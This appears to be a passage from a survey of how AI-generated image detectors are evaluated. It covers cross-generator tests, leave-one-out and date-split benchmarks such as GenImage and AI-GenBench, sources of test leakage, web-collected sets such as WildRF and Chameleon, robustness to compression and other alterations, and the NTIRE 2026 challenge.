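The simplest design trains a detector on one generator and tests it on the others. Zhu and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50 detectors, one on each generator in GenImage, and tested each detector on all eight generators. The table gives accuracy in percent, with training generators in rows and test generators in columns.

| Trained on | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | Wukong | Midjourney | GLIDE | ADM | VQDM | BigGAN |
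|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 54.9 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 56.6 | 52.0 |
| SD 1.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 52.7 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Wukong | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Midjourney | 76.4 | 76.9 | 71.4 | 98.8 | 78.9 | 64.1 | 52.5 | 50.1 |
| GLIDE | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 99.9 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 74.0 |
| ADM | 53.1 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 58.6 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 61.5 | 88.3 |
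| VQDM | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 60.1 | 50.7 | 99.9 | 66.8 |
| BigGAN | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 68.4 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 99.9 |

Every detector was at least 98.8% accurate on images from the generator it was trained on. On images from the other seven, accuracy averaged 62.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The six pairings among Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong raise that average considerably, because a detector trained on any one of them recognises images from the other two. Without those six pairings, the average is 57.8%, and accuracy is below 60% in 36 of the remaining 50.

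The matrix is not symmetric. A detector trained on ADM scored 97.1% on GLIDE, but one trained on GLIDE scored 56.0% on ADM. The result of a test with a single training generator therefore depends on which generator the researchers choose. Zhu and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion 1.4 for their main comparison of detectors because its row had the highest average, 72.1%. That average includes the detector's scores on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself and from its two near-copies. If the three related generators count as one, the Stable Diffusion 1.4 detector averages 55.8% on the other generators, behind the detectors trained on ADM (71.7%), Midjourney (64.1%) and GLIDE (56.4%).

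Training on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images became a convention anyway. *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) did so, as did *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which then tested the same detector on seven benchmarks. The differences in format and size between GenImage's real and fake images affect these results too. Some later papers, including *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), compress all the fakes as JPEGs to reduce the format difference.

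Newer generators show the same pattern. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested detectors on AI-generated scientific figures. After training on figures from Google's Nano Banana, the detector Effort scored 97.57% on that generator but 28.40% on figures from OpenAI's GPT image model.

### Leaving out one generator

A detector in use would train on every generator available, so a more realistic design trains on all but one and tests on the one left out. Repeating this for each of G generators gives a leave-one-out score:

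LOO = (1/G) × Σ A(all except g → g)

A(x → y) is the accuracy of a detector trained on x and tested on y, and the sum runs over every generator g.

The weakness of this design is clearest with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Suppose a benchmark contains Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Midjourney, and the detector can learn only the trace of the Stable Diffusion decoder. If version 1.5 is left out of training, the detector learns the trace from version 1.4 and catches every held-out image. If Midjourney is left out, it detects no Midjourney images. The first result does not show generalisation, because the detector has only recognised a trace it trained on. Both versions continue training from version 1.2 with the same settings, and differ in the number of extra steps, 225,000 for version 1.4 and 595,000 for version 1.5.

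The GenImage matrix shows how little separates them. For two generators a and b, the average benefit of having trained on the generator in the test is

E(a, b) = ½ × [A(a → a) − A(b → a) + A(b → b) − A(a → b)]

For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney, E is ½ × [(99.9 − 76.4) + (98.8 − 54.9)], or 33.7 percentage points. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, it is ½ × [(99.9 − 99.8) + (99.9 − 99.7)], or 0.15 points. Testing on version 1.5 after training on 1.4 is almost the same as testing on new images from 1.4.

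Near-copies also inflate the leave-one-out average. In GenImage, three of the eight generators would each have a close relative in the training set when held out. A detector that scored 99.5% on those three and performed at chance on the other five would average about 69%.

The release date of the held-out generator also matters. *GenSyn10* (2026) contains 60,000 images from FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as a held-out fourth generator. All its images use the same prompt format and resizing method, so these are unlikely to explain differences between generators. However, the held-out model is from 2024 and older than the other three. A good score would show that the detector can handle an earlier model, but its users will need it to handle newer ones.

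### Leaving out a whole family

Removing a whole family from training also removes the generators most similar to the held-out one. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025), a review, calls this cross-family testing and makes it one of its criteria for judging published methods. The usual example is training on GANs and testing on diffusion models. *Generalizable Synthetic Image Detection via Language-guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) cites two earlier studies in which detectors trained this way failed, and Ojha and colleagues found the same. Similarly, in the GenImage matrix, the detector trained on BigGAN averaged 52.7% on the seven diffusion models.

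Keeping the test generators out of training does not ensure that their families are new to the detector. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (2026) divides AIGIBench into eight generators for training and eight different ones for testing. The training half includes ProGAN, R3GAN, DALL-E 3, FLUX.1-dev, two tools that place a given subject in a new picture and two face-swapping tools. The test half also contains GANs and subject-placing tools such as InstantID.

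A detector can also do better on a generator from a different family than on one from the family it was trained on. In GenImage, the detector trained on the diffusion model ADM scored 88.3% on BigGAN but only 53.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, another diffusion model. Part of the reason may be that ADM and BigGAN were both trained on ImageNet photographs and generate pixels without the Stable Diffusion decoder. A designer who wants to keep related generators out of training should therefore compare decoders and training data as well as generation methods, and check the cross-generator matrix for high scores between generators from different families.

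### Splitting by release date

In the most demanding design, researchers train a detector on images from generators that existed at a given date and test it on images from those released later, which is the situation a detector's operator faces. The training set can still include generators related to the test generators, but only those an operator would have had at that date.

Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, introduced this test with 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023, from the early diffusion model DDPM to Adobe Firefly. They added the generators to the training set one at a time in release order. At each stage, they continued training a ResNet-50 detector from its previous weights, using all the fakes so far and photographs from LAION-400M. For Midjourney and Firefly, whose exact versions were not public, they used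 the date they collected the images in place of a release date.

Generators were added to the training set one at a time. Once a generator was included, the detector separated its images from photographs perfectly and recognised at least 96% of them, and this did not deteriorate as more generators were added. Results on the next generator, not yet in the training set, were more mixed. The ROC-AUC was 0.98 or higher for DDIM, four versions of Midjourney, the retrieval-based model RDM, two versions of Stable Diffusion and the diffusion transformer DiT, but recall on fake images varied much more. On GLIDE, the third generator, the detector had a perfect ROC-AUC but caught only 15% of the images at its threshold. On Firefly, the last one, recall was still fairly low after training on all 13 earlier generators.

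Adding the original latent diffusion model to the training set sharply improved ROC-AUC on RDM, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and adding Midjourney v3 raised recall on v4 and v5 much more than adding v2 had. Epstein and colleagues inferred from this that Midjourney had changed substantially between v2 and v3. However, Midjourney supplied 68% of the fake images in the training set and DALL-E 2 supplied only 2,000 images, so a generator's influence may partly reflect how many of its images were included.

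### AI-GenBench

*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) turned this design into a public benchmark with fixed rules. It covers 36 generators released between March 2017 and August 2024, sorted into nine windows of four. Each generator contributes 4,000 fakes for training and 1,000 for evaluation. The fakes come from 12 existing collections, and an equal number of photographs come from ImageNet, COCO, LAION-400M and RAISE.

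| Window | Generators | Release dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CycleGAN, Cascaded Refinement Networks, ProGAN, StarGAN | Mar–Nov 2017 |
| 2 | SN-PatchGAN, BigGAN, IMLE, StyleGAN | Jun–Dec 2018 |
| 3 | GauGAN, StyleGAN2, DDPM, CIPS | Mar 2019–Nov 2020 |
| 4 | VQGAN, GANsformer, ADM, StyleGAN3 | Dec 2020–Jun 2021 |
| 5 | LaMa, FaceSynthetics, ProjectedGAN, Palette | Sep–Nov 2021 |
| 6 | VQ-Diffusion, Denoising Diffusion GAN, GLIDE, Latent Diffusion | Nov–Dec 2021 |
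| 7 | Midjourney, MAT, two versions of Diffusion-GAN | Feb–Jun 2022 |
| 8 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, DeepFloyd IF | Aug 2022–Apr 2023 |
| 9 | Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3, FLUX.1 dev and schnell | Jul 2023–Aug 2024 |

At step k the detector trains on windows 1 to k, starting from the weights of the previous step. It then faces three tests. "Past period" covers the windows it has trained on, "next period" covers only window k + 1, and "whole period" covers both. The headline score is the average of the eight next-period results:

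Next period = (1/8) × Σ AUC(detector after step k, window k + 1), for k = 1 to 8

The rules are meant to make methods comparable. Each training image may appear in at most four altered versions, and every evaluation image goes through the same simulated sharing process, with compression, blur, noise, resizing and cropping. Methods may not train on extra data but may use general-purpose pretrained networks. The most demanding baseline takes about a day to train on one workstation graphics card.

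The baselines used three pretrained networks. For each one, the team trained either the whole network or only a final layer on fixed features. The table gives next-period results on resized images, which usually worked better than crops.

| Pretrained network | Trained part | ROC-AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 CLIP | Whole network | 0.818 | 73.42% |
| ResNet-50 CLIP | Final layer | 0.777 | 69.85% |
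| ViT-L CLIP | Whole network | 0.920 | 85.28% |
| ViT-L CLIP | Final layer | 0.885 | 76.25% |
| ViT-L DINOv2 | Whole network | 0.942 | 84.09% |
| ViT-L DINOv2 | Final layer | 0.885 | 79.34% |

DINOv2 had the highest ROC-AUC of the baselines, 0.942, but classified only 84.09% of images correctly, so its threshold was probably in the wrong place, as with GLIDE. CLIP had a lower ROC-AUC but slightly higher accuracy, so the best baseline depends on the metric.

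The average also does not show when the failures happened. The largest drop came when detectors trained on the first seven windows were tested on the eighth, where Stable Diffusion first appears, even though they had already trained on Midjourney and on Latent Diffusion, Stable Diffusion's direct predecessor. A smaller drop came at the sixth window, with GLIDE and Latent Diffusion. Because the headline score averages eight results, one failure has a limited effect. For instance, seven scores of 0.97 and one of 0.75 would average about 0.942.

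The windows hold equal numbers of generators but cover different lengths of time. The sixth covers about a month and the ninth more than a year, so "next period" can mean next month or next year. The eighth window contains three versions of Stable Diffusion and the ninth two of FLUX.1, so a detector that handles either family gets credit more than once. The list also includes tools designed to fill in missing parts of pictures, such as LaMa and MAT.

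#### Later work on the benchmark

Pellegrini and colleagues planned to add windows for newer generators, but their follow-up study, *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025), still used the original 36 generators. It compared training methods on four pretrained networks and repeated most experiments with three random seeds. In September 2026, Gushchin and colleagues still listed FLUX.1 as the benchmark's newest generator. The benchmark's results therefore do not cover GPT-Image 2, Nano Banana or the other services in the earlier sections.

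In the follow-up study, the DINOv2 baseline had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 on past generators and 0.946 on the next four, a direct measure of how much prior exposure helps. Training for four passes over the data instead of one raised the score on the next four generators from 0.946 to 0.971. Imitating the benchmark's simulated sharing process during training raised it from 0.946 to 0.956. A version combining these choices reached 0.974 in a single run, the highest score reported on the benchmark.

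The study also found that training on extra altered versions of each image had almost the same effect as making extra passes over the data, but the rules limit only the altered versions. A team with more computing power can therefore still gain an advantage by making more passes.

The study also compared ways to retrain a detector. Training only on the newest window lowered DINOv2's next-period ROC-AUC from 0.946 to 0.917 and its past-period score from 0.993 to 0.962. Keeping some older images, but fewer from each generator as it aged, gave 0.934 and 0.987 with about 43% as much training as full retraining. Restarting from the original pretrained weights at each step gave a next-period score of 0.912, worse than continuing from the previous detector.

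### Keeping some generators in every split

AI-GenBench compares seen and unseen generators at different steps of training, while REALIS compares them within one test. Gushchin and colleagues included five generators (DeepFloyd IF, FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, Infinity-8B, OmniGen2 and Ovis-Image) in the training, validation and test sets. The test set also includes five generators that are absent from training: FLUX.1-dev, Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HiDream-I1-Full and Lumina-Image 2.0. Researchers can therefore test a detector on both groups with the same photographs and selection process.

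Training on a generator's images made little difference to detection on average. For detectors trained on REALIS, the mean ROC-AUC on the validation set was 0.864 for seen generators and 0.870 for held-out ones. On the test set, the means were 0.865 for seen generators and 0.853 for held-out ones. Whether a generator was used in training therefore did not explain how easy its images were to detect, and the held-out Playground v2.5 was among the easiest.

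A detector's training data may still be important. The training and held-out groups contain different generators, so comparing them cannot separate the benefit of training on a generator from differences in how hard the generators are to detect. FLUX.1-dev counts as held out, although its relative FLUX.1-Kontext-dev is in the training set. The 19 training generators are also varied enough that many new models may resemble one of them. In GenImage, where each detector trained on a single generator, the benefit of having trained on the tested generator was often more than 30 points.

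A second training run would separate the effect of exposure from the difficulty of the generators. Researchers would train each detector once with group A but not group B, and once with B but not A, then test both versions on both groups. The formula for E above gives the benefit of exposure, because every generator appears once as seen and once as unseen. This requires one additional training run per detector, much less training than a full leave-one-out test.

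All 16 generators in REALIS-Expert, the hardest set, are missing from the training data. Mean ROC-AUC falls from 0.859 on the test set to about 0.75 on REALIS-Expert. Gushchin and colleagues also selected the REALIS-Expert images for difficulty, so the drop cannot be attributed to new generators alone.

### Grouping results by release date

A benchmark with a fixed training set can still sort its test generators by date. Giakoumoglou and colleagues sorted their 33 test generators using the dates of Chameleon, a web collection they had used to choose the checkpoint (saved version) of each detector to test. Chameleon's creators described it in June 2024 and released it in December 2024, so it cannot contain images from generators released later. The table gives mean ROC-AUC for detectors trained on the same images. The column for older generators is calculated from the other figures.

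| Detector | All 33 generators | 21 released after June 2024 | 14 released after December 2024 | Other 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 0.822 | 0.827 | 0.825 | 0.820 |
| RINE | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.870 |
| B-Free | 0.916 | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.937 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.958 |
| FOX | 0.961 | 0.948 | 0.934 | 0.981 |

The 33 generators include the newest 14, so comparing the first and third columns understates the gap between old and new. FOX, the best detector, averages 0.981 on the older generators and 0.934 on the newer ones. Most of that gap comes from FLUX.2-klein-9B, without which FOX would average about 0.965 on the newer group. DINO-MAC ranks second on the older generators and third on the newer ones.

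The cut-off dates apply to the choice of checkpoint, not to the training data. The training data includes a few images from GPT-Image-1, a predecessor of two test generators, GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2. The newer group is therefore new relative to Chameleon, but not always relative to the training set. A true forecast would require every test generator to be newer than every training generator.

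Dates also help when researchers do not know which generators made the images. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested published detectors on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and on photographs matched by year. Fake recall fell steadily over this period while the false positive rate stayed about the same, so the detectors seem to be less sensitive to newer fakes.

### How a held-out test can leak

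A test leaks when the detector or its developers have information about the supposedly unseen images. Prompts and photographs are one source of leakage. GenImage uses the same class names and ImageNet photographs throughout, so keeping Midjourney out of training changes the fakes but not the photographs. The detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 54.9% accurate on Midjourney, so if it recognised nearly every photograph as real, it caught only about 10% of the fakes. AI-GenBench uses different photographs for training and evaluation but takes them all from the same four collections. Epstein and colleagues used different prompts for training, validation and testing, and REALIS splits its data by prompt.

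#### Thresholds, checkpoints and settings

Choosing a threshold on the test generators can hide a serious failure. Epstein and colleagues' detector had a perfect ROC-AUC on GLIDE, so some threshold would have separated all the fakes from all the photographs. A researcher who chose that threshold on GLIDE images could report nearly 100% for a detector that would have missed 85% of them in use. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) avoids this by choosing each threshold on a validation set from the training generators, latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1, and applying it unchanged to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

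The choice of checkpoint can matter as much. GenImage has no official validation set, so *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images* set aside a random 10% of its training images. This keeps test images out of checkpoint selection, but images from the training generator may be too easy to show which checkpoint generalises best. In experiments by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, every adapted version of the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.999 on such images. On the GenImage generators, the checkpoint that did best on those images scored 0.950, while the checkpoint that did best on Chameleon scored 0.997.

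In the same experiment, the two checkpoints scored 0.826 and 0.972 on Chameleon itself. The second score is not a fair estimate of performance on new web images, because the researchers picked that checkpoint for its Chameleon score. Giakoumoglou and colleagues use Chameleon for validation and leave it out of their main results. Using it for both would make a detector look much better than it should.

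Design choices can leak in the same way. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* compares training methods by next-period ROC-AUC and then reports the winning combination with the same score. The paper's most useful alteration also copied the processing that the benchmark applies to its evaluation images. The gain is probably not just luck, because longer training helped all four networks and the improvement was larger than the variation between runs. Still, 0.974 is likely somewhat optimistic for future generators. A fairer procedure would choose the settings on the early windows and report results only on the later ones.

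#### Public test sets

Repeated use can weaken a test set even if nobody trains on it. Suppose researchers test 200 versions of a detector on the same 2,000 images, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. The standard deviation of each measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2000), or about 0.67 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best one would score about 91.8% by chance. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect of chance is smaller. However, researchers also keep the ideas that work on familiar generators and drop the others. Papers were still reporting results on GenImage's public test images in November 2026, more than three years after its release. Competitions can reduce the problem by keeping their test images secret.

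#### Pretrained networks

The hardest leak to control comes from the large vision models on which most recent detectors are built. Their developers train them on billions of web images, some of which may come from the generators excluded from the detector's own training data, so cleaning that data does not remove the leak. This makes the simulated past in AI-GenBench unrealistic. Its CLIP model was trained on CommonPool, a web collection published in 2023, so a detector that is supposed to be trained only on the generators of 2018 starts from a network that may have been trained on images from much newer ones.

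*Simplicity Prevails* (2026) argues that exposure to generated images during pretraining helps explain why recent vision models detect them so well, even when researchers train only a simple classifier on the models' fixed features. As generated images spread across the web, newer models are more likely to encounter them. Models that learn from both images and text may also see captions that identify pictures as AI-generated.

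*Detect Fake with Fake* (Otake, Fukuhara et al., 2024) provides evidence that such exposure can help. It replaces CLIP in an existing detector with SynCLR, a model pretrained entirely on synthetic images. On GANs that the detector had not trained on, accuracy rose by 4.73 percentage points and mean average precision by 10.32. The comparison does not measure the effect of synthetic images leaking into the pretraining data of ordinary models, because SynCLR differs from CLIP in more than its data, and only a fraction of the images in a web collection are synthetic.

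Pretrained models can also learn good features without exposure to generated images. The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* describes DINOv2 as trained only on real images, yet notes that its features separate real and generated images well. It also warns that future models may learn from contaminated data. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared eight pretrained models with the same classifier on five GenImage generators. DINOv3 had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.988 and DINOv2 0.947, which fits the idea that newer web data helps. But V-JEPA 2, from 2025, scored 0.691, well below the 0.881 of CLIP, from 2021. The training method evidently matters a great deal, and comparing different models cannot separate its effect from that of exposure.

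Directly measuring the effect of generated images in pretraining would require training the same vision model twice on the same web images, once with the generated ones removed. None of these studies did so, and removing them reliably would itself require a good detector. An easier check is to test on generators released after the pretrained model. Meta released DINOv3, the model underlying FOX, in August 2025, so its training data cannot include images from Z-Image-Turbo or GPT-Image-2, which came out later. FOX still had a ROC-AUC above 0.9 on both, so it can detect images from a generator that was absent from its pretraining data. On FLUX.2-klein-9B, which also came out later, it did little better than guessing.

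## Images collected from the web and competitions with hidden tests

In the tests described so far, researchers usually knew which model had made each fake, but moderators and journalists rarely do. They check pictures from strangers, which platforms have often recompressed. Web collections reproduce these conditions, but their builders know less about each image. Competitions use controlled images and withhold the labels so that nobody can tune a detector to the final test.

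### Images found by their tags

*Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (2024) introduced the detector LaDeDa and WildRF, a collection of images from Reddit, X and Facebook. According to *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), the collectors searched by hand for hashtags such as #photography and #nofilter to find photographs, and #midjourney and #aigenerated to find fakes. The collection has 2,150 images of each class from Reddit, 340 from X and 160 from Facebook. The original protocol trains detectors on 1,200 Reddit images of each class and tests them on 750 others from Reddit and all the images from X and Facebook.

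The labels are therefore the users' own statements, and some will be wrong. The photographs from X and Facebook date from 2021 to 2024, when anyone could post a generated picture under #photography. Cazenavette and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting only pages from before 2021. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, and the detector's own mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, a detector with true accuracy a will appear to have accuracy

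a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a at 95% and e at 5%, the measured accuracy is 90.5%. A perfect detector would score 95%.

The scores suggest that most of the tags are right. Guillaro and colleagues trained their detector on COCO photographs and regenerated copies, so it never saw the tags, yet it reached 97.4% balanced accuracy against them on the images from X. The table gives ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy for three versions of the detector that differ only in the fake images used to train them.

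| Training fakes | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from text descriptions | 0.978 / 72.5% | 0.844 / 67.2% | 0.961 / 68.1% |
| Copied through the autoencoder | 0.989 / 97.5% | 0.778 / 75.5% | 0.948 / 91.1% |
| Regenerated, with varied replacements | 0.990 / 95.6% | 0.958 / 86.3% | 0.997 / 97.4% |

Reddit was the hardest platform in WildRF for all eight detector versions that the team trained, but the exact reason is unknown. A tag like #midjourney identifies a product but not its version, and #aigenerated identifies neither. The Reddit images date from 2017 to 2022, so the fakes among them must come from early generators. The version trained on autoencoder copies scored only 52.2% on DALL-E 2, a generator from 2022, so images from similar models could explain why it ranked the Reddit images poorly. The researchers could have checked this if the generators had been recorded.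 The Facebook part has only 160 fakes, so the margin of error for recall can reach 7.7 percentage points.

SynthWildX has 500 photographs and 1,500 fakes from X. It also relies on tags, but its fakes come from three known generators, so researchers can report a separate score for each. In tests by Guillaro and colleagues, two published detectors, NPR and LaDeDa, did little better than guessing on it.

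The choice of images is probably a bigger problem than wrong labels. Users who tag a picture #midjourney are not trying to fool anyone, while moderators worry most about generated pictures without such a tag. The real and generated images may also differ in subject, since a search for #streetphotography returns mostly street scenes and one for #midjourney returns the subjects that Midjourney users prefer.

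### Chameleon

Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*, tried to collect only convincing fakes. They used GPT-4 to write search words and gathered more than 150,000 generated images from ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib, three sites where people share AI art. They used the same search words to collect more than 20,000 real images from Unsplash, a free photo site, and similar platforms. The team then removed duplicates, images smaller than 448 × 448 pixels, sexual or violent content, and images that matched their prompts poorly.

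Chameleon contains 11,170 generated images and 14,863 photographs, mostly between 720p and 4K in resolution. Twenty workers screened the generated images without knowing where they came from. For each image, two of them judged whether a camera could have taken it, and the team kept it only if both called it real.

The labels depend on the sites' own categories, and the exact generators are mostly unknown. Many users worked with Midjourney, DALL-E 3, or Stable Diffusion with LoRA weights trained on private images. Some adjusted their settings hundreds of times, a step missing from script-generated collections.

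Yan and colleagues trained nine existing detectors and their own, AIDE, on three training sets. The table shows five of these detectors after training on all of GenImage. The last two rows are for simple rules and were calculated from Chameleon's category counts.

| Detector or rule | Fakes caught | Photographs recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 9.9% | 99.3% | 60.9% |
| PatchCraft | 1.4% | 96.5% | 55.7% |
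| NPR | 1.7% | 100.0% | 57.8% |
| UnivFD (Ojha and colleagues) | 85.5% | 41.6% | 60.4% |
| AIDE | 26.8% | 95.1% | 65.8% |
| Call every image real | 0% | 100% | 57.1% |
| Call every image of people fake, and the rest real | 52.5% | 75.0% | 65.4% |

Most detectors labeled nearly every image as real, so their accuracy is close to the share of photographs in the set. UnivFD instead flagged more than half of the photographs as synthetic.

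The last row shows a weakness in the collection. Chameleon has 5,865 fakes and 3,713 photographs of people, but 313 fakes and 3,998 photographs of animals. The rule about people uses no trace of generation, yet only one of the 30 results that Yan and colleagues report, AIDE's 65.8%, beats the rule's accuracy, and none beats its balanced accuracy of 63.8%. The same search words did not produce matched content, because the sites' users make many portraits and the two-worker test then kept some subjects more often than others. A detector that has learned to associate faces with fakes could gain several points from this imbalance. Scoring each category separately would remove most of the advantage.

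The low scores have several possible causes besides new generators. Websites usually recompress uploads, which would mislead a detector that had learned from GenImage that fakes are lossless files. Chen and colleagues improved results on Chameleon by training on copies with matched frequencies, which fits this explanation. The photographs also come from a site with its own contributors and file processing, so real and fake images differ in more than whether they were generated. Gushchin and colleagues found that the published FreqNet detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.311 on Chameleon, far below chance, which suggests that it relied on a cue that was reversed in this collection.

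Later detectors improved slowly at first. *MiraGe* (2025) describes a detector that scored above 90% on GenImage and UniversalFakeDetect but 69.06% on Chameleon, and attributes the lower score to the manual refinement of Chameleon's fakes.

### Should test images be hard for people?

Chameleon's selection rule is based on the assumption that fakes which fool people are the ones worth testing, and many fakes now do. Das's report for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, found that US adults correctly identified about 71% of images from early Midjourney models, but only 54% from models released since 2025. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people in an online quiz and found that 62% were correct. The two studies used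 different mixes of images and people, so the gap between 54% and 62% is not a trend.

Selection strongly affects such results. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* describes an experiment that repeated a set of prompts without anyone picking the best outputs. Participants classified these uncurated images much more accurately, so how hard an image is for people to classify depends partly on how many attempts its maker discarded.

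Benchmarks have good reason to include images that people cannot judge, because a detector adds little when a moderator can see at a glance that an image is fake. An obvious flaw, such as a hand with six fingers, may also make an image easy for a detector that uses a vision-language model to judge content. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, AIDE's accuracy on AIGCDetectBenchmark fell from 92.8% to 76.7% without its content features, so detectors can use more than fine pixel patterns.

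People look for wrong shadows, waxy skin and odd hands, while many detectors measure patterns that nobody can see. An image that fools every viewer may still carry a clear decoder trace, and one with an obvious mistake may have lost its trace in a screenshot. Human error is therefore a poor guide to whether an image carries a trace, and selecting images by it can have little effect on detectors. In REALIS, the stricter check of visual quality for the hardest set barely changed the mean ROC-AUC of published detectors.

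Chameleon's images are also large, and that alone may make them harder for detectors. When Gushchin and colleagues sorted the open-weight part of REALIS-Expert into five groups by resolution, detectors missed many more fakes in the two highest groups, even after weighting each generator equally. They caution that resolution and subject may be correlated. A researcher could test whether the Chameleon images that fool people are also harder for detectors by running the same detectors on generated images that the workers recognised as fake and on ones they accepted as real, matched for size and source site.

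The two-worker rule is also noisy. An image that each worker would call real half of the time has a one-in-four chance of passing. As people's accuracy approaches 54%, passing depends less on image quality and more on luck. A benchmark meant to measure human difficulty would do better to show each image to many people and publish the share who were fooled, instead of discarding the images that fail. Detector scores could then be plotted against that share.

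### Fakes in circulation, and images that researchers share themselves

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) contains 1,975 images from 2024, collected from social media and from users of a deepfake-checking service. There is no record of how each image was made, so the labels rely on expert judgement and the generator is usually unknown. The ROC-AUC of open-source image detectors was 45% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as forensic analysts. The collection includes manipulated photographs as well as fully generated images, so the drop partly reflects a different task. People also submit pictures to a checking service because they already suspect them, so the photographs in such a collection are odder than most.

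Researchers can instead send known images through real platforms. According to Gushchin and colleagues, TrueFake and RRDataset, both from 2025, cover transmission through social platforms, and RRDataset adds difficult content and re-digitisation. Re-digitisation means turning a displayed or printed picture back into a file, for example by photographing a screen. Because researchers know the origin of each picture, the labels do not depend on tags that may be wrong or boastful. Researchers can also compare an image before and after sharing to separate the platform's effect from the generator's.

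A platform can change its compression without notice, so results from this approach may hold only for the period of collection. A single upload also does not reproduce what happens to a popular picture, which may be screenshotted, cropped and reposted many times.

### What alterations do to a detector

In laboratory tests, light processing was enough to reduce detectors' accuracy substantially. Yan and colleagues recompressed the 16 subsets of AIGCDetectBenchmark as JPEGs. At a quality of 95, a change most people would not notice, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 75.5% for AIDE, from 89.3% to 72.5% for PatchCraft and from 83.8% to 53.6% for LNP. Reducing the quality further to 50 lowered AIDE's accuracy by only another 6 points. Most of the loss came from the first re-save, as in Grommelt and colleagues' experiments.

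REALIS offers a more varied test, with 35 alterations in 11 groups, including blur, noise, ordinary and neural compression, cropping, invisible watermarks and deliberate attacks. For each image, the software picks one to five groups, takes one alteration from each and applies them in random order. Each alteration has five strengths, from barely visible to severe, and moderate strengths are the most common. The software records the whole chain of alterations, which nobody can do for a picture found on the web.

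Detectors that retrain on REALIS may practise only on classical alterations such as JPEG compression, blur, noise and cropping. Neural codecs, chains of repeated compression, attacks and watermarks appear only in the test. Four retrained detectors had almost the same ROC-AUC on the untouched open-weight images of REALIS-Expert, but differed widely after alteration:

| Retrained detector | Untouched | Altered |
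|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.851 | 0.634 |
| SPAI | 0.827 | 0.594 |
| DRCT | 0.826 | 0.685 |
| UFD (Ojha and colleagues) | 0.823 | 0.752 |

UFD scored highest on the altered set, at 0.752, while the best conventional detector without retraining scored 0.550. Across all detectors, scores on untouched and altered images had a rank correlation of 0.81, so a clean test partly predicts robustness, but it would have put these four in the wrong order.

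Alterations also change the type of error. Among 14 detectors at a threshold of 0.5, repeated compression and JPEG mainly increased the number of missed fakes, while neural compression mainly made the detectors flag real photographs as fake. These false alarms matter on the web, where a real photograph may have passed through an app that uses neural compression. A vision-language model in the same comparison flagged more photographs and missed fewer fakes after every group of alterations, because it tended to label damaged-looking images as fake.

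Vision-language models with no training as detectors had a median ROC-AUC of 0.625 on the untouched images and 0.538 on the altered ones. The best of them on altered images, Gemma-4 31B, reached 0.622, which is higher than the best conventional off-the-shelf detector but far too low to rely on.

### The NTIRE 2026 challenge

In a competition, many teams build detectors for one test whose answers only the organisers know. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent one, which ran alongside a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR. The dataset has 108,750 photographs and 185,750 generated images from 42 generators released between 2022 and 2026, and includes 36 kinds of alteration. 511 people registered and 20 teams submitted valid final entries.

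The photographs come from three web collections, CC12M, CommonPool and RedCaps. The organisers wrote prompts from descriptions of the photographs and matched the real and fake images in resolution, shape and JPEG quality. The training set had about 277,000 images, with fakes from 20 open generators and 12 kinds of alteration. Most of the strongest open models and all the closed services appeared only in the validation and test sets. The organisers never put both a photograph and the fake made from its description in those sets, so that a detector could not compare the two.

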